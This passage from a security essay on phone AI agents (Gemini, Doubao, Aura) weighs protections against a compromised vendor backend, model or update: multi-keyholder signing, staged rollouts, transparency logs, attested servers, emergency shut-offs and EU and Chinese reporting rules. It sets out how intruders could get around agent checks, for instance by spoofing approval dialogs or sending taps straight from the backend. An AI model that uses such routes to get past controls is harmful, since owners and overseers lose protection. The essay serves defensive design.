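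Isolation made the agents at most 5.15% slower than ordinary programs on the same machine. With the larger of two small models, for example, the median time for a travel-planning request rose from 462 to 485 seconds. Those times are long because the team used an inexpensive prototype board, since no processor with the necessary features was on sale at the time of the tests. The team expects modern phones to be much faster.

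### Which failures the checks would survive

The table compares four kinds of check against five failures. "Android's session rules" means the permission, lock check, app boundary and app list that apply to Gemini. "Agent's own limits" covers Gemini's confirmations and Doubao's refusals. AgenTEE has no column because it doesn't check actions. The entries follow from who can change each check, and nobody has tested them in a real attack.

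| Failure | Android's session rules | Agent's own limits | Aura's kernel | Bank's own checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False command from the server | Hold between apps, not inside an allowed app | Fail if the server decides when to ask | Fixed rules hold; the validator might not | Hold |
| Changed model | Hold between apps, not inside an allowed app | Fail if the model decides when to ask | Fixed rules hold; the validator might not | Hold |
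| Malicious update to the agent | Hold between apps, not inside an allowed app | Fail | Fixed rules hold; the validator might not | Hold |
| Malicious update to the system | Fail | Fail | Fails if the intruder can also sign the kernel | Hold in part |
| Changed policy | Fail if the intruder can edit the list or switches | Fail | Fails if the intruder controls the registry | Hold |

A malicious system update is the hardest case because the operating system draws the dialogs and delivers the taps. A compromised system could display "$40 to Maria" while the owner's fingerprint approved $400 to someone else. A check on the phone therefore protects best against an intruder who has reached the agent's backend or app but not the phone's system software. The backend is also the part that changes most often and communicates with every phone. If the system software is compromised, the bank would still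 have the real amount and recipient on its own computers and could delay an unusual payment.

### Whether fixed rules can work

A fair objection to fixed rules is that software can't tell the purpose of a tap from its coordinates. The same tap might confirm a dinner the owner wanted or one an intruder wanted. Aura uses a language model to judge the purpose, which brings back the uncertainty that the rules were supposed to remove.

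Rules that limit the consequences of an action can work without information about its purpose. The check in the payment example needed only the amount and the recipient. Android already lets apps supply such details through AppFunctions, in which an app offers named functions and the agent calls one with specific values. According to utzcoz, Android checks the agent's permission and any restrictions set by an employer before it passes on the call. It also keeps a log for seven days. The log includes the reason for each call, such as a user's question or a schedule, but the agent supplies that reason, so a compromised agent could falsify it. Google can also use its configuration system to update the list of agents allowed to call AppFunctions, which raises the same problem as the list of apps.

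A spending limit that seems strict for one phone can still allow large losses across a fleet. If every phone let the agent spend $50 a day without asking, an intruder who controlled ten million phones could spend up to $500 million a day. Requiring the owner's approval for every new recipient would protect owners better than a low spending limit, because the intruder's accounts would be new to nearly all of them. It wouldn't prevent malicious orders from shops the owner already uses, but the intruder would find it much harder to turn those orders into money.

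People may also approve dialogs by habit, especially when they see many of them. If an intruder sent an unwanted payment request to all ten million phones and only 5% of owners approved it, that would still be 500,000 payments. But the other 9.5 million owners would have seen a request they never made, and enough of them would complain for the vendor and the banks to learn of the attack quickly. An altered request in the middle of a genuine task is more dangerous, because the owner expects a dialog and may not read it closely.

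Owners can get into the habit of approving dialogs without reading them, which is a good reason to show fewer dialogs with better information. If a dialog appears only for new recipients or large sums, and states the recipient and the amount, the owner has a reason to read it. Gemini's "Always allow" setting instead removes the session dialog altogether. On its help page, Google says monitoring is the most important way for owners to protect themselves and makes them responsible for what Gemini does. This asks a lot of owners, because the feature's main attraction is that it works in the background.

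The best-supported objection is that strict rules make an agent less useful. Komsiyski relaxed Android's app boundary for this reason. Zou and colleagues observed that Doubao worked with fewer and fewer apps as it avoided banking and messaging, which made it safer but less practical. In their own test, Aura's validator wrongly blocked one of the 35 ordinary tasks. One error is too few for a reliable estimate, but at that rate a fleet running two million tasks a day would have about 57,000 wrongly blocked. Owners and manufacturers would soon look for a way to turn the validator off. Aura already has a "Performance Mode" that skips the slower checks.

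Aura's high success on ordinary tasks shows that agents can be more tightly controlled and still be useful when apps offer proper functions, but each app's developer has to build them. Until most do, a phone could apply strict rules to payments, messages, deletions and security settings, and leave the agent free to do lower-risk tasks such as comparing taxi fares. An intruder could still waste the owner's time, but that would do far less harm.

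### When banks and apps refuse

Some of the strongest checks on phone agents so far have come from companies that don't run them. A break-in at ByteDance would not have removed the obstacles that its agent, Doubao, met in WeChat and Chinese banking apps, because ByteDance does not control the apps' detection software or the companies' servers. The later protocol for refusing automation is more convenient for everyone but protects less against a compromised vendor, because it works only if ByteDance honours the refusals.

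The app companies had commercial reasons to act as well as security ones. According to Zou and colleagues, services such as WeChat and Taobao resist agents partly because agents bypass the screens where the apps show advertisements and recommendations. ByteDance also competes for users' attention with the companies that own these apps. A shopping site that blocks an agent may be doing so more to protect its advertising revenue than to protect its customers' money.

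A block works equally well against an intruder whatever the company's reason for it, but the reason affects which apps block the agent and for how long. Companies that fear losing advertising will block agents that only browse, which makes the agents less useful to owners and adds little safety. An app that doesn't depend on advertising may still let the agent send money or private files. The companies protecting their advertising may also drop the block once ByteDance offers them a share of the revenue, which would remove the protection against a break-in.

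The detection is crude, and the software that apps use against malware may treat a legitimate agent's taps as an attack. Zou and colleagues describe this as a choice between weakening that software and shutting out the agent entirely. If the phone could prove to an app that an approved agent was acting, a bank wouldn't have to block everything the agent does. It could let the agent read a balance but require the owner's fingerprint for the most dangerous action, a transfer.

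## Limits on what the vendor can send

A vendor can set up its systems so that no single person, key or server is enough to change a whole fleet of phones. These limits work best when something outside the vendor's control enforces them, because an intruder with enough access can switch off a rule that exists only in the vendor's software.

### Approval by several people

With threshold signing, phones accept a release only if a minimum number of keyholders have approved it. In one version, the phone stores the public keys of five keyholders and counts the valid signatures. In another, the vendor splits one private key into five shares, and any three holders can together produce an ordinary signature without assembling the whole key. The second version suits Android, which compares an update's certificate with the installed app's and has no rule for counting three signatures out of five.

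Sigstore is a free service for signing open-source software. When it created its most important keys in 2021, it gave them to five people from companies and universities and required signatures from three of them for any change.

Suppose each of five keyholders has an independent 0.01 chance of being compromised in a given year. The chance that an intruder gets at least three keys is:

10 × 0.01³ × 0.99² + 5 × 0.01⁴ × 0.99 + 0.01⁵ ≈ 0.00000985

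That is about one in 100,000, compared with one in 100 for a single key. But if all five people keep their keys in the same model of device, and that model has a one-in-100 chance of an exploitable flaw, the risk rises back to about one in 100. Even a one-in-1,000 chance of a shared flaw makes failure about 100 times as likely as the one-in-100,000 estimate.

An intruder can also deceive all the keyholders at once. In February 2025 thieves, whom the FBI linked to North Korea, took about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit, whose wallet required several people to approve each transfer. The thieves had altered the wallet software that all the approvers used, so their screens showed a routine transfer. If SolarWinds had required five keyholders to sign its software, they would probably have signed the altered version too, unless each had built the software separately and compared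 the results.

Vendors can apply the same idea to commands. After the attack on Stryker, CISA urged organizations to use a Microsoft Intune setting that requires a second administrator to approve erasing devices or changing apps, scripts and administrators' roles. It also advised restricting which devices each administrator can act on, which limits the damage if the approval rule fails. An agent vendor could require a second approval to edit the system prompt or start sessions on many phones.

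McMurry (2026), in *CISA Got It Partially Right. Here's What They Missed*, objected that an intruder with the highest level of administrator access can appoint the second approver. McMurry's company sells security services, but the objection is sound. A second approval adds little unless a separate group controls who can approve.

### Separate jobs for separate keys

The Update Framework, which Samuel, Mathewson and colleagues described in 2010, is designed on the assumption that attackers will eventually steal some of a vendor's keys, so it limits each key to a narrow task.

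| Role | What its keys sign | What a thief with only those keys could do |
|---|---|---|
| Root | The list of valid keys for every role | Replace the other keys, then sign malicious software |
| Targets | The fingerprints of genuine files | Nothing without the snapshot and timestamp keys |
| Snapshot | A record of which file lists are current | Nothing without the timestamp key |
| Timestamp | A short-lived statement of the latest snapshot | Hide new updates until older signatures expire |

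The timestamp key has to be on a server because the vendor uses it constantly. The root keys are rarely needed, so several people can keep them offline. If someone steals a lesser key, the root keyholders can replace it by signing a new list of keys. On Android, by contrast, a thief with an app's old signing key can authorise a new key just as the vendor can.

Sigstore uses the framework to distribute its own keys. The protection is weaker when a vendor releases software so often that it keeps the targets keys on a server too. An intruder who took the targets, snapshot and timestamp keys could sign a malicious update.

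Researchers in the United States later adapted the framework for cars and called it Uptane. Automotive Grade Linux, an open-source system for vehicles, supports it. A car contains dozens of small computers, and the manufacturer has to choose the right software for each. Uptane uses two repositories for this. One lists all the genuine software and uses offline keys. The other, called the Director, is online and sends each car instructions on what to install.

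The car's main computers install a program only if both repositories list it. An intruder who controlled the Director could send a car an unsuitable mix of genuine programs but could not add a malicious one. Some less powerful computers check only the Director's signature, so they depend on the main computers for the full check.

A phone-agent vendor could treat prompts, settings and models in the same way. Release staff would sign each approved version offline, and the servers could use only those versions. Someone who tampered with the prompt, as happened with Grok, could then at worst select an unsuitable approved version, unless they could also change the software that checks the signatures.

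However, nobody can sign the agent's taps in advance, because each tap depends on a screenshot that does not yet exist. An intruder who sends taps directly from the backend would bypass all signature checks on the prompt and the model.

### Releasing to a few phones first

In a staged rollout, a vendor releases a change to a small share of devices and widens the release only if nothing goes wrong. Google's Play store, for example, lets developers choose the percentage of users who receive an update and halt the rollout if problems appear. If the first stage covers 1% of ten million phones and a fault shows up there, 100,000 phones are exposed. CrowdStrike adopted staged rollouts for its configuration files after its July 2024 outage.

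The first stage may be too small to reveal a rare fault. If the whole fleet runs two million tasks a day, the first 100,000 phones run about 20,000 of them, so a fault that affects one in 10,000 tasks would appear only about twice a day.

A staged release can miss a delayed fault even if the fault affects every phone. Suppose the vendor widens a release to the whole fleet over a week, and the fault appears on the tenth day. All ten million phones will have it by then. An attacker can arrange such a delay, as Keenadu's operators did. A backdoor set to activate on a date after the rollout would pass through every stage undetected.

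Urgent security fixes create pressure to skip the stages. Suppose criminals are taking over 10,000 phones a day in a fleet of 10 million through a known flaw, and the vendor has a fix. If the vendor holds the fix at 1% of the fleet for one day, criminals take over about 9,900 more phones. If the fix has a one-in-1,000 chance of containing a fault that would show within that day, the delay spares an average of 9,900 phones from the fault. Because the two numbers are equal, the vendor should hurry if the criminals do more harm to each phone than the fault would. CrowdStrike faced the same pressure because it used its configuration files to respond quickly to new threats.

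An intruder could also set the rollout to 100%. To prevent this, phones could refuse any release until it had been public for a day. Emergency releases could skip the wait but would need more signatures than usual. The intruder would then have to obtain those extra signatures or keep the malicious release unnoticed for a day.

### Public records of releases

A transparency log is a public, append-only record of releases. It lets outsiders detect software made for selected targets, which a signature check cannot do because a signature can be valid even if no other phone received the same software.

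Google's *Pixel Binary Transparency Technical Details Page* explains that the log for its Pixel phones is a Merkle tree. The log combines the fingerprints of releases in pairs, then combines the results in pairs until only one fingerprint, called the root, remains. Changing any old entry would change the root. The log's operator can prove that a release is in a log of a million entries by supplying only about 20 fingerprints, or 640 bytes if each is 32 bytes.

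A dishonest operator could still show one log to its victims and another to everyone else. Independent witnesses can prevent this by signing the root they see, so a phone can check that it has the same root. *Binaries Under Doormats* describes Google's log as independently witnessed. Its author, davek, helped write Google's announcement that the log would cover more than the Pixel system.

The expanded log covers Google's production apps released after 1 May 2026 and parts of Android that Google updates separately, according to Help Net Security's *Google expands Android Binary Transparency to counter supply chain attacks*. Apps that Google last updated before that date are missing. CERT.UG's *Google Android Binary Transparency Expanded to All Production Apps*, a notice from Uganda's computer emergency team, points out that a build signed with a stolen key or tampered with by an insider can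 carry a valid signature and still be absent from the log.

A public record of releases would help against attacks like the one on Notepad++, in which intruders sent malicious updates to a few chosen users. It would help less against an attack like the one on SolarWinds, because the company's normal release process would have logged the altered software as genuine. The record would preserve the evidence, but someone would still have to examine the release and recognise the malicious code.

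Google has published tools that let users and researchers check a phone's software against the log. These tools make it possible to detect unlogged software, but a phone that refused such software automatically would protect its owner sooner. Chrome and Safari already do something similar by rejecting a website's certificate unless it comes with proof that the issuer submitted it to public logs.

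The log also covers more software on some phones than on others. Pixel owners can check both the system and Google's apps, while Galaxy owners can check Google's apps but not the rest unless Samsung publishes comparable records. Doubao's assistant is not a Google app, and ByteDance's white paper on the phone does not mention a public log.

### Servers that prove what they run

A public log of phone software doesn't cover the vendor's backend servers, where an intruder can act fastest. Verifiable cloud computing extends public logging to those servers. When a server starts, its hardware records the software's fingerprint and signs it with a key built into the chip. The phone checks that signature, compares the fingerprint with a public log, and encrypts its request so that only a server running the listed software can read it.

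Apple's Private Cloud Compute, announced in 2024, works this way. It handles AI requests that are too demanding for Apple's devices. An iPhone sends data only to servers it can verify are running publicly logged software. Apple promised to publish each production version within 90 days of logging it so that researchers can inspect it. Apple also left out the tools that administrators normally use to log in to a running server, so an employee's stolen password should not be enough to change what the server does.

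If a phone agent worked like this, and the phone accepted actions only from a verified server, an intruder could not simply replace the model's taps with their own. The intruder would have to log a malicious version of the server software publicly or find a flaw in a genuine one. This protection is much stronger than ordinary encryption, which proves only that the server belongs to the vendor.

Google has a similar system, Private AI Compute, which it describes as protecting data that proactive features such as Magic Cue process in the background. It says that many Gemini features instead use the same infrastructure as its other products. Google has not said which of the two handles Gemini's task automation, including screenshots from a taxi booking. It also says that "key parts" of its AI security architecture are open-source, publicly logged and audited.

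In 2024 Google set out a demanding standard for such systems. Anyone would be able to rebuild the trusted base software from its source code and confirm that the result matched both the public log and the software running on the servers. Outsiders could then detect whether an intruder had altered a release after the programmers wrote it, as happened at SolarWinds.

ByteDance claimed less when it launched the first Doubao phone. Its white paper, in Phala's translation, says that key cloud services ran in hardware-protected containers that isolated users' data. But it also says the company was still building remote attestation, which lets a server prove what software it is running, "over the long term".

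Doubao's top grade for verifiable cloud computing in September 2026 suggests that ByteDance has made progress. But the grade reflects only what testers found at the time. A public log would let outsiders check every later version.

Proof of which code a server runs does not show that the code is safe. The listed program may have a serious flaw, and if the proof covers only the program, the server can also run it with a malicious prompt.

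The hardware can fail too. In October 2025 researchers demonstrated TEE.fail, an attack that extracted the secret keys behind such proofs from servers with Intel and AMD processors. The attack required physical access to the machine. Both companies said their products are not designed to resist such attacks, so the hardware may not protect against a dishonest employee in a data centre.

### Emergency shut-off

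A shut-off can limit the damage after the other measures fail. ByteDance's white paper sets a 96-hour limit for repairing critical services in an emergency. The hypothetical intruder who commands phones from the backend would reach all ten million in under three hours, so a vendor needs a way to stop the agent long before a repair is ready.

If intruders have locked the vendor out of its own backend, a company with separate access to the phones could still act. Google, for instance, can remotely disable or remove harmful apps on Android phones that use its services, and it removed malware called DroidDream this way in March 2011. The NaviX Ultra lacks those services, so ZTE would be the natural choice to have a separate way of disabling Doubao.

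An automatic cut-off could stop an attack faster than any person could. McMurry proposes ending an administrator's sessions after five device erasures in 15 minutes. At Stryker, by the lower estimate of the damage, the attackers erased five devices in less than a second. An intruder who knew the limit could stay below it, but could then erase only 384 devices a day, at four every 15 minutes.

A simple count would not work for a phone agent that handles millions of legitimate tasks. The vendor would have to look for unusual patterns, such as thousands of phones paying the same new recipient. Those patterns are harder to define, and a wrong definition would interrupt honest customers.

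The shut-off is another central power. Someone who stole it could stop every agent at once, demand a ransom to restore them, or cut off disabled owners who depend on the agent to use their phones. A government could order the vendor to use it during a protest. Stopping an agent partway through a task may also leave a taxi on its way to the wrong address.

Phones can reduce these dangers by accepting "stop" as the only command from the switch, so that a thief could cause an outage but not unauthorised actions. The vendor also has to decide how many people can use the switch and how many of them must agree. If any one of five independent holders can stop the fleet, and each has a 1% chance of being compromised in a year, the chance of a wrongful shut-off that year is about 4.9%. Requiring two holders lowers it to about 0.1%, but delays the response to a real emergency until the second person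 acts. The vendor could let any single holder pause the agent for an hour and require two to keep it off for longer.

### Legal duties in Europe and China

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to report serious security problems in digital products sold in the EU. This requirement took effect on 11 September 2026, according to NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act*. The Act's full product security rules follow in December 2027.

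Manufacturers must report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting and severe incidents that affect a product's security. They have 24 hours to give a first warning and 72 hours to provide a fuller notification, according to the *CRA Single Reporting Platform Factsheet* (2026) from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. A final report is due within 14 days of a fix for a vulnerability, or within a month for a severe incident. ENISA's reporting platform was running by 14 September, according to *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* (Markovic, 2026).

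The reports go to ENISA and a national response team. In exceptional circumstances that team may delay sharing a report with its counterparts in other countries, according to the European Commission.

In *CRA Reporting*, Brombach (2026) reads the reporting duties as covering a break-in at a manufacturer's internal systems only if it could compromise devices in use. On that reading, a vendor would probably have to report that an agent's signing key had been stolen even if nobody had yet misused it. The Act also counts cloud processing as part of a product if the manufacturer designed it and the product needs it to work, which seems to describe an agent's backend.

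These duties don't restrict what a vendor can send, and a 24-hour deadline is too slow to stop an attack that takes three hours. They could help other vendors that share a model provider or a code library with the compromised vendor. They may have little effect on Gemini's task automation for now, because Google hasn't announced it for any EU country.

China's rules apply more directly to phone agents. In May 2026 three government bodies issued general guidelines on AI agents, according to Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026). A phone also needs a network licence before it can go on sale in China. The NaviX Ultra received one on 1 September, according to 科技日报's *全球首款AI智能体手机获入网许可* (2026). Four more agent phones, three of them from Honor, had licences by the end of the month, according to Yicai Global's *China Clears Four More AI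 Agent Smartphones for Network Access* (2026).

On 6 November the industry ministry published a notice on phones, tablets and wearables with preinstalled agents. Manufacturers must keep a device consistent with its licensed version, and must report major changes and have the device tested, according to 每日经济新闻. Each agent should also have a unique identity code.

The notice subjects agent upgrades to outside review. Before an upgrade, a manufacturer must file a plan stating the timing, the number of devices, the groups of users and the safeguards, according to 东方财富网's *智能体终端准入新规落地 端侧AI迈入全链条合规时代* (2026). Some companies used to release upgrades first and file the paperwork later. After the upgrade, the manufacturer submits a report, and the ministry consults experts before the manufacturer can formally offer the service, according to 东方财富网's *AI观察｜手机里预装的智能体要“持证上岗”了* (2026).

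This resembles a staged rollout with a reviewer from outside the company. The duty falls on the phone's manufacturer, so ZTE would have to file plans for upgrades to ByteDance's assistant, which gives ZTE a reason to examine them. The notice also forbids agents to operate an app unless its developer has agreed by electronic signature, so Doubao's voluntary protocol for refusals now has a legal counterpart.

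The review is much better suited to catching careless releases than to stopping intruders, because an intruder would not submit a plan and phones do not check for the ministry's approval before installing an update. Expert review could also delay an urgent repair, and neither of the two accounts of the upgrade rules mentions a faster procedure for urgent cases. The accounts also leave unclear whether a new system prompt on ByteDance's servers counts as an upgrade, although it could change the behavior of every phone's agent within minutes.
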